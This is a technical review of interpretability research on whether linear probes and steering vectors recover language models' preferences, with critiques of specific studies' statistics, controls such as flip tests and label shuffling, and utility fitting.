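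The third row of the table shows the effect of patching only the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell. They include neurons that promote toxicity and became weaker, and neurons that oppose it and became stronger. Leaving out the neurons whose contribution rose helps explain why toxicity is lower in this row than with full DPO in two models. The result is strong evidence that DPO's effect on toxicity isn't confined to a few neurons, but it doesn't show that DPO needs exactly this set.

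These results are compatible with those of Raina and colleagues, because a low-rank change can be spread across thousands of neurons that each contribute a little to a shift along a single direction.

### Can a probe read the training signal?

Another approach is to check whether a probe can recover people's feedback from a trained model's activations. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) defined *learned feedback patterns* as changes in activations that arise during preference training and improve performance on the training task. They tested how closely these patterns match the original feedback.

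One task rewarded three small models for positive words, using a list on which people had rated each word from −4 to +4. Probes then predicted each word's rating from the trained models' activations. The predicted and actual rankings hardly agreed. Kendall's tau, which is 0 for no association and 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.02 and 0.09, and only one of the three values was statistically significant. The probe on one model predicted −0.81 for "precious", which people had rated 2.7. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, with accuracies between 76% and 92%.

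In two other tasks, Marks and colleagues used DPO to train models to be either helpful and harmless or toxic. Probes distinguished text that the training favoured from text it disfavoured with at least 99.8% accuracy. But these texts were deliberate rewrites that differed clearly in qualities such as toxicity, and the models may have represented these qualities before DPO. The paper reports accuracies only for trained models, so they don't show what training added.

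In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using versions of the UltraFeedback dataset, and compared the models before and after training. They trained difference probes at every layer on 10,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The table shows the probes' accuracy at the best layer.

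| Method | How it trains the model | SmolLM3 | Llama-3.2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning from a reward for each response | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | Compares average log-probabilities within pairs | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| GRPO | Rewards a response relative to others for the same prompt | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
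| KTO | Labels single responses as desirable or undesirable | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| DPO | Compares probabilities with a reference model | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| ORPO | Imitates chosen responses and penalizes rejected ones | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |

KTO and GRPO raised the accuracy with which a linear probe could read preferences in all three models, by 5 to 16 percentage points. DPO and ORPO lowered it by 4 to 6 points in Llama and Qwen, but not in SmolLM3. Random sampling of 10,000 pairs would produce an error of only about 0.4 points, but the paper doesn't report how much the accuracies would vary if the training were repeated.

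Each method's probe pairs came from the version of UltraFeedback that method used, which complicates comparisons between methods. Different data can't easily explain the gap between GRPO and PPO, or between DPO and SimPO, because the methods in each of those pairs used the same version. KTO's gains are harder to interpret because its version contained separately labelled responses instead of comparisons, which may have made its probe's task easier.

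Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause with *crosscoders*. A crosscoder learns one list of features from the activations of two models and gives each feature a direction in each model. Comparing the two directions shows whether training has rotated, strengthened or weakened the feature. All six methods kept most of the original features. DPO rotated more of the shared features than KTO did, while ORPO weakened many of them.

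Rotation alone can't explain DPO's lower accuracy. If every feature rotates together, rotating the probe's weights to match keeps its accuracy the same. To lower accuracy, the features would have to move relative to one another in a way that makes differences between chosen and rejected responses harder to separate. The crosscoders give limited evidence about this because 94% to 97% of their features had stopped activating by the end of training.

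A drop in probe accuracy doesn't establish the paper's claim that DPO and ORPO "degrade understanding of preferences". The DPO loss rewards changes in the probabilities of whole responses and doesn't require chosen and rejected responses to be linearly separable at any hidden layer. On MT-Bench, where another language model scores conversation quality out of 10, Llama went from 6.33 to 6.45 after DPO and Qwen from 7.35 to 7.39. After KTO, all three models scored slightly lower than before. These differences are small, but they give no sign that better separability goes with better answers.

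ORPO badly damaged two of the models, lowering Llama's MT-Bench score to 2.12 and Qwen's to 5.41. ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, so the settings may have caused the damage, rather than the method itself. Its lower probe accuracy is weak evidence of what successful ORPO training would do.

The starting models had also already received instruction tuning, so the experiment measured the effect of additional training. Sinha and colleagues used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to some of them. They applied it only to the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Training all the weights on another dataset could have different effects. The contrast between SmolLM3 and the other two models already shows that a method's effect depends on the starting model.

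### Which features does training use?

Ferrao and colleagues examined which kinds of features help reduce a preference loss. They froze two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and used an existing sparse autoencoder to break the activations of one middle layer into tens of thousands of features. They then trained an adapter to reduce the SimPO loss on UltraFeedback by strengthening or weakening these features. Because the adapter could act only through features with written descriptions, they could inspect what it changed.

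A language model sorted the descriptions into categories. "Style" included punctuation, lists and length, while "alignment" included honesty, ethics and harm. The adapter increased the share of active features related to style by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one, and reduced the share related to alignment by 44% and 54%, respectively.

Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the adapter's changes to one category at a time:

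| Changes switched off | SimPO loss, 2 billion parameters | SimPO loss, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

Style features therefore mattered much more for reducing the loss, especially in the smaller model. This matches the evidence that length and formatting influence many preference labels, but the labels here came from a reward model and may reflect its biases. The language model's categories also agreed only moderately with a human's in most cases. Even when Ferrao and colleagues assumed that every feature wrongly placed in either category had no effect, the average style feature mattered at least three times as much as the average alignment feature.

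They also trained new adapters that couldn't change style features. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 56.1% to 60.1% for the smaller model and from 62.1% to 62.8% for the larger one. Both models also had a higher preference loss, so some of what lowered the loss before had not made the models more truthful.

The adapters performed worse than ordinary training in other respects. With the original adapter, the larger model's answers beat those of a reference model only 0.2% of the time, down from 34.7%, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 75.7% to zero. The same model scored 77.8% on that test after ordinary SimPO training. Ordinary training can change every layer and doesn't have to work through the autoencoder's features, so it may rely less on style than the adapter did.

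## Does a probe on activation differences recover the preference?

A difference probe can predict someone's choices without recovering the preference behind them. It can use any feature that differs between the two items, and its scores usually form a consistent ranking even if the chooser's preferences don't.

### A Bradley–Terry model with a linear score

Ordinary logistic regression on the difference $z = h_A - h_B$ predicts

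$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

where $b$ is an intercept. Swapping the items changes $z$ to $-z$, and the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B should still sum to one. They do so only if $b = 0$. An intercept of 0.5 would make the probe prefer one copy of a response to an identical copy 62% of the time, merely because of the order of subtraction. Without the intercept, this is the Bradley–Terry model with $w \cdot h$ as the score.

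Subtraction removes the score's zero point and anything else that adds the same vector to both activations, such as the topic of a shared prompt. But it doesn't remove shared information that affects the two activations differently. If a network represents length along one direction for medical questions and another for legal ones, the difference between a long answer and a short one will still reveal the topic.

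Subtracting one activation from the other leaves every feature that differs within the pair, including unwanted ones. Like a reward model, the probe may rely on length if accurate answers are usually longer. It may also pick up how a response ends, since researchers often take the activation at the last token.

A probe can fit its training labels even when they are random, because activations have so many dimensions. With 500 pairs and activations of 4,096 numbers, some $w$ will normally reproduce all the labels, so only accuracy on held-out pairs is informative about whether the probe recovers the preference.

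### Transitive by construction

If the researcher runs the network separately on each item, $h_A$ is the same whatever A is compared with, so each item has one score. If A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C, and the probe's probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true for any $w$, including a random one, so a consistent ranking from the probe isn't evidence that the chooser or the network has coherent preferences.

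High accuracy doesn't provide that evidence either, unless the test pairs form loops that could reveal a cycle. If someone always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can predict more than two of the three choices. A probe that predicted 95% of choices across many complete triples would therefore show that the choices nearly fit a ranking. But counting cycles in the choices would show the same thing without using activations.

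A difference probe also can't show that a network represents preferences only as comparisons. Kirin (2026), in *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States*, studied Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. A linear probe on differences predicted 84.5% of choices in HH-RLHF, while a linear probe that labelled single responses as chosen or rejected was right only 21.75% of the time. Kirin concluded that the model's preferences were mainly relational. But a linear probe on differences is equivalent to scoring each response separately and subtracting the scores. Labelling single responses is harder than comparing them because it needs a threshold that works across all prompts.

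An accuracy far below the 50% expected by chance also suggests that pairs were split between the training and test sets. If a chosen response is in the training set and its rejected partner is in the test set, a probe that has memorized the prompt will tend to label the partner as chosen. A careless split instead inflates the accuracy of a difference probe. If $z$ is in the training set and $-z$ is in the test set, the test label follows directly from the training label. Keeping both responses and both orders of a pair on the same side of the split prevents these errors. Kirin's 84.5% is well above the 72–75% that the paper gives for standard reward models on HH-RLHF, so a leak between the training and test sets may have inflated it.

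### When both items share a context

Transitivity is no longer guaranteed if the network reads both items in one prompt. *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2023) introduced a "Bradley–Terry probe" for this setting. The paper asked models which of two words was more positive and took the activation at each word. Language models read from left to right, so the second word's activation can depend on the first word, but not the reverse.

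The network could therefore complete the comparison before the probe reads the activations. Suppose the first word always scores 0, and the second scores 1 if it wins and −1 if it loses. These scores can reproduce a cycle among three words, whichever word in each pair comes first, because a word's score depends on its opponent.

Each activation also contains information about the word's position. If the difference between the two positions is roughly constant, its product with $w$ acts as an intercept, even though the formula has none. Tang and colleagues swapped the words at random so that position would not predict the answer.

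The experiments covered 13 models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, using moral and immoral actions, positive and negative emotions, and pairs of integers. The training labels were the models' own answers for seven models and came from the word lists for the other six. Averaged over models and layers, the probe was right for 88% of actions, 94% of emotions and 83% of numbers. An older method, which measures whether a word's activation is closer on average to positive or negative examples, scored 84%, 93% and 75%. When trained on one of these tasks and tested on another, the probes reached 93%, compared with 91% for the older method.

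Tang and colleagues then applied these probes to comparisons that the models declined to make. For Mistral, the probes scored European countries above African ones in about 66% of pairs. This is evidence that the activations associate European countries with positive words or larger numbers. It is weaker evidence that Mistral prefers them, since it made no choices that could confirm the probes' predictions.

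### Three methods, three directions

Logistic regression is only one way to find a direction. Suppose activations have just two coordinates, length and accuracy, and we subtract the rejected response from the chosen one in every pair. The differences average 1 on both coordinates. They are normally distributed and independent, with a standard deviation of 2 for length and 0.5 for accuracy. In matrix form,

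$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma$ the covariance. Three common methods give these results:

| Method | Direction | Length weight to accuracy weight | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | $\mu$ | 1 to 1 | 83% |
| Logistic regression | $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ | 1 to 16 | 98% |
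| First principal component | Greatest variation, ignoring labels | 4 to 1 | 73% |

The difference of means weights accuracy and length equally because chosen responses lead by the same amount on both, on average. Logistic regression also accounts for how reliable each lead is. Accuracy varies little, so a one-unit lead in accuracy is a much better guide to the choice than a one-unit lead in length. In this example, only logistic regression recovers the weights that produced the choices. Principal component analysis doesn't use the choices and mostly finds length, which varies most.

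The directions can differ much more in a real network. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu et al., 2026) gave models conflicting instructions from the developer and the user about, for example, whether to answer in JSON or plain prose. It used probes to predict which instruction Llama-3.1-8B would follow. At each method's best layer, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes) was 81% for the difference of means, 92% for logistic regression and 97% for $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ computed directly.

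The difference of means and $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ were almost unrelated. Their absolute cosine similarity, averaged across layers, was 0.022, while two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012. Even the logistic regression direction and $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which coincide in the example above, had a similarity of only 0.296. They may differ here because the regression penalized large weights and there were only 5,000 data points.

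The direction that best predicted the outcome also wasn't the best one for steering. On four of the conflicts, Balp-Straffon and colleagues averaged the logistic-regression directions for each conflict and added the average to the activations. This raised how often Llama followed the developer from 13% to 53%. Adding $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which separated the outcomes better, raised it only to 16%.

Changing the prompts used to collect activations can change the direction too. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared seven kinds of prompt on a Llama 2 chat model. The resulting vectors pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well overall. Successful steering with one vector is therefore not enough to show that it is *the* preference direction.

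### Reading a judgment instead of asking for it

Developers often ask a language model which of two texts is better. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, tested whether probes on the model's activations could give a better judgment than the model's own answer. They put both texts in one prompt and completed it once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2". The probe's input was the activation at "1" minus the activation at "2". Because this input compares two answers about the same pair, the probe doesn't guarantee a transitive ranking of the texts.

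Before subtracting one answer's activations from the other's, Maiya and colleagues centred the activations for each answer on their average. This removes the constant difference between the tokens "1" and "2" and any constant tendency to favour one position. They then found directions with logistic regression, or with principal component analysis when they had no labels.

The experiments covered 15 models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. Three datasets concerned the quality of summaries and stories, and three tested common sense, such as choosing the sensible ending of a story. For every model except the smallest, probes based on principal components agreed with the correct or human answers better than prompting did. Logistic regression trained on 5,000 labelled examples did better still. It also beat versions of Gemma 2 fine-tuned on the same number of examples, though the fine-tuning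 made only one pass through them.

The transfer results suggest that the unlabelled direction is more general than a preference between texts. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Maiya and colleagues took the direction from one dataset and tested it on the other five, using the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Whichever dataset the direction came from, it scored about 0.99 on story endings, 0.95 on another common-sense test and 0.70 to 0.77 on text quality. The direction may represent whether the answer just given is correct, which would be less useful for questions of taste. Maiya and colleagues similarly suggest that the probes may detect a model's belief in its own statements.

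They also removed the probe directions from five models' last-token activations while prompting the models to judge text. F1 changed by at most 0.03, so these directions weren't necessary for the prompted judgments.

### Spreading a few labels over a large dataset

A probe may be useful to a developer with only a few labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) trained probes on 500 labelled pairs and used them to label up to 50,000 more. Each probe learned to classify single responses as chosen or rejected, and the response with the higher score in each pair was labelled as preferred. The table compares these probes with the instruction-tuned model prompted as a judge.

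| Model and method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters: probe | 57.7% | 62.1% | 75.3% |
| Same model: prompted | 49.6% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters: probe | 61.5% | 60.2% | 79.0% |
| Same model: prompted | 48.7% | 54.4% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters: probe | 58.2% | 62.6% | 77.7% |
| Same model: prompted | 51.2% | 63.4% | 85.0% |

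The probes used activations from models that had only been pretrained, and training the models further changed probe accuracy by less than three points. The probes clearly beat prompting for the two smaller models. For Gemma, prompting matched the probe on UltraFeedback and beat it on Nectar. A classifier made by fine-tuning the smallest model on the same 500 labels did about as well as that model's probe on HH-RLHF, worse on UltraFeedback and ten points better on Nectar.

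The probes' 60% accuracy on HH-RLHF is well below the 72–75% that standard reward models reach. Galatolo and Beloucif argue that 60% is close to the limit, because annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time. But a predictor can match the labels more often than two annotators agree. If every pair were equally hard, a predictor that always picked the more popular response would match about 76% of the labels.

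The probe's labels were still useful for training. With DPO on HH-RLHF, models trained on them beat models trained directly on the original 500 labels in four of five cases, as judged by another language model. Training directly on original labels became better once there were between 1,000 and 2,500 of them.

The results with IPO, which uses a squared loss and a finite target, are harder to interpret. In a small human evaluation on HH-RLHF, a Llama model trained with IPO on probe labels beat one trained on 50,000 original labels in 76% of comparisons. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on random labels won more often than those trained on probe labels in all ten settings. A high win rate after IPO training therefore isn't good evidence that the probe recovered the annotators' preferences.

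### What a contrast finds without labels

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which looks for a model's knowledge without labelled examples. It takes a statement and creates two versions, $x^+$ ending in "true" and $x^-$ ending in "false". A linear probe gives each version a probability $p$ of being correct, and training minimizes the average of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\big[p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big]^2$$

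The first term requires the probabilities of the two versions to sum to one. The second rules out the trivial solution of 0.5 for both. A probe that assigned probability 1 to the true version and 0 to the false one would have zero loss.

Many other probes would also reach zero loss. For any property that some statements have and others lack, such as mentioning an animal, a probe could give $x^+$ a probability of 1 if the statement has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and give $x^-$ the opposite. The probabilities always sum to one and are never uncertain, so the loss is zero. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made this argument in a 2023 reply. Their experiments also showed that such methods can find a more prominent feature instead of knowledge. For example, when they added one of two irrelevant words at random to each prompt, the probes tended to predict which word was there.

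When both versions of a statement contain the same irrelevant word, subtracting their activations removes the word's effect only if the word adds the same vector to both. If the network also represents a combination of the word and the ending, that combination differs between the two versions and remains after subtraction.

The same problem arises with preferences. Let $x^+$ end with "the first response is better" and $x^-$ with "the second response is better". A probe that detects whether the ending names the longer response is perfectly consistent and has zero loss, even if the chooser prefers short responses.

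Principal component analysis depends on a similar assumption, that the intended feature varies most once the activations are centred. Maiya and colleagues found that whether this holds depends on the layer. The F1 scores of their unlabelled probes were about 0.5 in early layers, then jumped to as much as 0.8 within the first half of the network. Logistic regression improved smoothly, because it only needs the feature to be present, not dominant. They also cite evidence that a prompt such as "You are a smart professor" can change what the unlabelled probes detect.

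Even when the direction found without labels is the intended one, its sign is arbitrary, because a direction and its opposite explain the same variation. Telling which end is preferred still requires a few labelled choices.

### Controls for other explanations

Swapping the order of the responses shows whether position affects the choice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a 2026 study of model judges, GPT-4o-mini favoured the response shown first on 21 of 29 questions. A probe trained on such a judge's choices could predict them well from the responses' position. Encoding the responses separately removes position from the activations but not its effect on the labels, so the judge must also be given each pair in both orders.

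Shuffling the labels tests whether a method finds structure where there is none. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues did this, accuracy fell from as much as 97% to just under 50%, as it should. When Galatolo and Beloucif shuffled the labels in their plots of activations, the centres of the chosen and rejected groups came together, which they took as confirmation of "genuine preference structure". But shuffling would have the same effect if the chosen and rejected responses differed only in length, because it breaks the link between the labels and every feature.

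Shuffled labels would also have been a useful check on their report that the two groups differ by 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations across all the dimensions of the activations. If the groups were normally distributed and that far apart along one direction, a simple threshold would classify at least 90% of single responses correctly. The probes were much less accurate, even at the easier task of comparing pairs. Small sampling errors in thousands of dimensions can add up to a large apparent distance, and recomputing the distance with shuffled labels would show how much of it these errors could produce.

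A researcher can test whether a probe has recovered a specific alternative to the preference, such as length, by using matched pairs, in which both responses are equally long. Galatolo and Beloucif found that their probes' errors on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback were concentrated in such pairs. They suggest that these are the most subjective choices, but reliance on length would also produce this pattern. Training a probe only on matched pairs would help distinguish the two explanations.

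Baselines that never see the model's activations show how much of the result the inputs alone can explain. In the experiment on conflicting instructions, a classifier that knew only the type of conflict, the wording style and which side gave which instruction reached 80%. The difference of means scored 81%, almost no improvement, while the best probe added 17 points. Kirin checked two simple rules on HH-RLHF. Picking the longer response was right 45.6% of the time and picking the one with the larger activations 43.0%, so the opposite rules would reach at most 54% and 57%. In their study of models' preferences between tasks, Gilg and colleagues used a stronger baseline, a probe on a separate text encoder, which can detect topic and style as well as length.

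Testing a probe on new topics helps rule out features specific to one topic, but the probe could still rely on length or tone. A more demanding test uses pairs in which the suspected feature favours the wrong answer. Maiya and colleagues trained probes on the ordinary parts of LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which response follows an instruction, and tested them on the parts designed to mislead judges. Probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama were less accurate on the misleading parts, but their accuracy fell less than that of prompting on all but one of them.

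### A perfect score from a constant output

A linear difference probe without an intercept automatically reverses its prediction when the items are swapped, but more flexible evaluators may not. Kirin trained a small network to take Ouro's activations for two responses and output a positive number if the first was better. It scored 100% on both the training and test pairs but learned nothing about preferences. The chosen response always came first in the data, so the network could succeed by outputting about +13 for every pair.

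Kirin's *flip test* exposes this by swapping the responses and checking whether the sign changes:

$$f(A,B) \approx -f(B,A)$$

For one pair, the network gave 13.16 in the original order and 13.05 after the swap.

Kirin then trained a new evaluator with the responses in random order. It reached 95.2% on test pairs that again listed the chosen response first. Across 100 pairs, its scores in the two orders had a correlation of −0.94, which Kirin took as evidence that it passed the flip test. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation, so it can't detect a constant bias towards the first response.

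The signs changed in only 25% of those pairs. When the sign stays the same, the evaluator is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it averages 50%. Even if it was right in both orders for every other pair, its overall accuracy was at most

$$0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 1 = 62.5\%$$

Further training largely removed the bias. By the fifth pass through the data, 96% of signs changed, and accuracy with the chosen response first had fallen to 62.4%. Kirin attributed the fall to overfitting, but most of the apparent loss probably occurred because the bias disappeared.

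One can prevent the problem by using half the difference between the evaluator's scores in the two orders:

$$g(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(A,B) - f(B,A)\big]$$

This always changes sign when the responses swap places. An evaluator that outputs +13 for every pair then scores zero on all of them.

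## Is there one coherent preference inside the model, and does the model use it?

Gemma-3-27B has a direction in its activations that predicts its choices between tasks, and steering along that direction can reverse those choices. But Gemma makes almost the same choices after researchers remove the direction. Other models' choices contain patterns that a single ranking with simple noise doesn't explain. The evidence so far also doesn't show that preference training created the direction.

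### Fitting a utility to a model's choices

Many researchers measure a model's preferences with a procedure that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues described in 2025. They show the model two possible outcomes, ask which it would prefer, and accept only "A" or "B" as an answer. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the procedure to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, using 144 descriptions of how an AI tutor might behave. GPT-5.1 compared each of the 10,296 pairs ten times, five times in each order. Fitting a Thurstone model with unequal spreads and no correlations to the answers gives each option a mean, which these studies call its utility, and a standard deviation.

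The fitted utilities predicted GPT-5.1's more frequent choice on 92.8% of pairs, and 99.8% of sampled triples contained no cycle.

The second figure is weaker evidence of coherence than it seems. Coin flips would avoid a cycle in 75% of triples, and many of Autenrieth's pairs were easy because each teaching principle had one description that followed it and another that contradicted it. Counting cycles also misses milder violations of transitivity.

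Another difficulty is that models often favour an option because of its position. Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders and treat a choice that changes with the order as a sign of near-indifference. But a position bias can hide a real preference. Suppose a model prefers A to B by 1 logit, and its position bias adds 3 logits to whichever option comes first. It picks A 98% of the time when A comes first and 12% when A comes second. The average is 55%, which corresponds to a preference of only 0.2 logits. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders would recover the true value of 1, although five answers per order are too few to estimate the log-odds well.

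Wording can matter too. Gilg and colleagues cite a warning from Ariba Khan and colleagues that the format of the questions substantially affects what such studies measure. In Gilg and colleagues' own experiments, adding "You are a helpful assistant" to the prompt hardly changed Gemma's fitted utilities, which correlated at 0.975 with the originals. But this was one small change, so the result doesn't show that the utilities are robust to wording in general.

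### Training a probe on the fitted utilities

Gilg and colleagues asked models to choose a task to carry out instead of a hypothetical outcome. Their 6,000 tasks came from real ChatGPT conversations, simple instructions, competition mathematics, requests that models tend to refuse, and prompts that set one value against another. After fitting a utility to each task, they trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to choose the penalty on large weights, and tested it on the other 1,000. The probe's input was the activation $h$ at the end of a prompt containing just one task, and its output was a predicted utility:

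$$\hat\mu = w \cdot h + b$$

Subtracting two of this probe's predictions gives $w \cdot (h_A - h_B)$, the same form as a difference probe. But a difference probe is trained on the choices themselves, including the inconsistent ones, while this probe is trained on utilities that have already smoothed out any inconsistency.

The correlations on held-out tasks were 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. They fell to 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen when the probe was tested on topics missing from its training data. These lower correlations pool the predictions for all 14 topics, so they partly reflect differences between topics and don't show how well the probe ranks tasks within a topic.

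The direction also depends on which tasks are included. When Gilg and colleagues left out the simple instructions and refitted the utilities and the direction, the remaining tasks' utilities correlated at 0.93 with the original ones, but the new direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the old one.

In the steering experiment that moved Gemma's probability of choosing a task from about 0.01 to 0.99, Gilg and colleagues steered the two tasks in each pair in opposite directions at layer 23. They used 150 pairs, each in both orders, and strengths from −6% to +6% of the typical activation length. Steering only one task had a weaker effect. When both tasks were harmless, steering one negatively could stop Gemma from choosing it, but steering it positively made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. They chose the range of strengths after seeing these results, but an effect this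 large is unlikely to depend on that choice.

### Does the probe detect more than content?

The probes that Gilg and colleagues trained on the two models beat those trained on a separate text encoder, especially on new topics. This is only moderate evidence that the models' probes detect an evaluation, because the encoder may represent the content less well than the larger models do.

Changing the context while keeping the task fixed is a better test. When the researchers added a sentence such as "You adore cheese", the change in the probe's prediction correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices on the targeted tasks. In another experiment, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character liked or disliked a subject. Of 50 tasks, the one matching that subject showed the largest change in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

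They also prompted Gemma to play an evil persona that enjoys cruelty. With no persona prompt, the probe scored answers to harmless requests 4.52 higher than answers to harmful ones. With the evil persona, it scored the harmful ones 1.15 higher. The encoder still favored the harmless ones, but by 1.01 instead of 3.23.

This reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the probe read the end of the answer. The gap shrank without reversing at the end of the request in both models and at the end of the answer in Qwen. But the encoder's ranking of true and false statements did reverse when the prompt included an instruction to lie. A text encoder's output can therefore also reflect what an instruction favours, so the baseline doesn't cleanly separate content from evaluation.

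### Do different personas share the direction?

Gilg and colleagues fitted separate utilities for Gemma's default persona, which they call the Assistant, and six others, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil persona. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's. Yet the Assistant's probe predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.24 when applied to activations under the evil prompt.

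A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in utilities. Gilg and colleagues argue that a probe that detected only the Assistant's preferences could not exceed a correlation of −0.15 with the evil persona's utilities. That limit holds only if the probe reproduces the Assistant's preferences perfectly, because an imperfect probe's errors may happen to match the evil persona's preferences. Predictions that correlate at 0.9 with the Assistant's utilities could correlate with the evil persona's at up to 0.30. Chance matches are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because the probes beat the corresponding baseline in all 42 combinations of one persona's probe with another persona's activations.

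The sharing is partial. When a probe trained on one of the six prompted personas was applied to another, its predictions correlated at 0.43 on average with the second persona's utilities, but at 0.67 with the first's. The predictions therefore still largely reflected the preferences of the persona the probe was trained on.

Results were mixed for personas created by fine-tuning rather than prompting. On Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model's probe beat the baseline for all 11 fine-tuned characters. But after Qwen was fine-tuned to be sadistic, its original probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadistic model's utilities, and a probe trained on the sadistic model correlated at 0.05 with the original model's utilities. These experiments used different models and different kinds of fine-tuning, so they don't show why the probe transferred in one case but not the other.

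Two results count strongly against the simple explanation that the direction represents compliance with the persona prompt rather than preference. First, the evil persona chose whichever task the researchers steered it towards, including helpful ones. If the direction represented compliance, steering towards either task should have made the persona choose the crueller one. Second, moving the persona's description to an earlier message left most of the effect intact, with probabilities from 0.10 to 0.90 instead of 0.06 to 0.94. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they don't rule out every explanation based on instruction-following or salience. For example, steering might mark a task as the one to carry out without making the model represent it as better.

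### Choices that one ranking doesn't explain

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one ranking can account for a model's choices. Seven open-weight models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger US city, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings, and answered repeatedly under each condition.

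The test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues rank the items by average win rate. For each triple in which $i$ ranks above $j$ and $j$ above $k$, they calculate the shortfall

$$\max\big(\max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\, 0\big)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the rate at which the model chooses $i$ over $j$. They then simulate choices from the best-fitting single ranking and compare the average shortfalls. The actual choices violated the condition significantly more than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. The excess remained when the team analysed each wording and order separately, so pooling different prompts wasn't the cause. Its size varied greatly, from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 9.2 for OLMo 3 on the runaway car.

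These simulations assume independent, identically distributed noise, meaning that every item's momentary value varies by the same amount and independently of the others. A single ranking can violate strong stochastic transitivity if some items vary more than others. Suppose A, B and C have means of 1.2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. A beats B 53% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 65% of the time. The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues use allows items to vary by different amounts, so the test doesn't rule out that model.

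That Thurstone model still can't produce a cycle, because the item with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example of a cycle from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

The team's own explanation is that the choices mix several consistent rankings. In their model, each answer comes from ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. That ranking has its own Bradley–Terry scores $\theta$ and its own chance $\alpha_k$ of a coin flip:

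$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\right]$$

They summarize the weights as an *effective number* of rankings, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k)$, which is 2 for two equally common rankings and 1.4 for a 90–10 split. The table shows their estimates, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure did not converge well.

| Model | Runaway car | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
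|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

The highest estimates are the least reliable. The model allows at most five rankings, and in simulations the method recovered up to four well but did worse with five.

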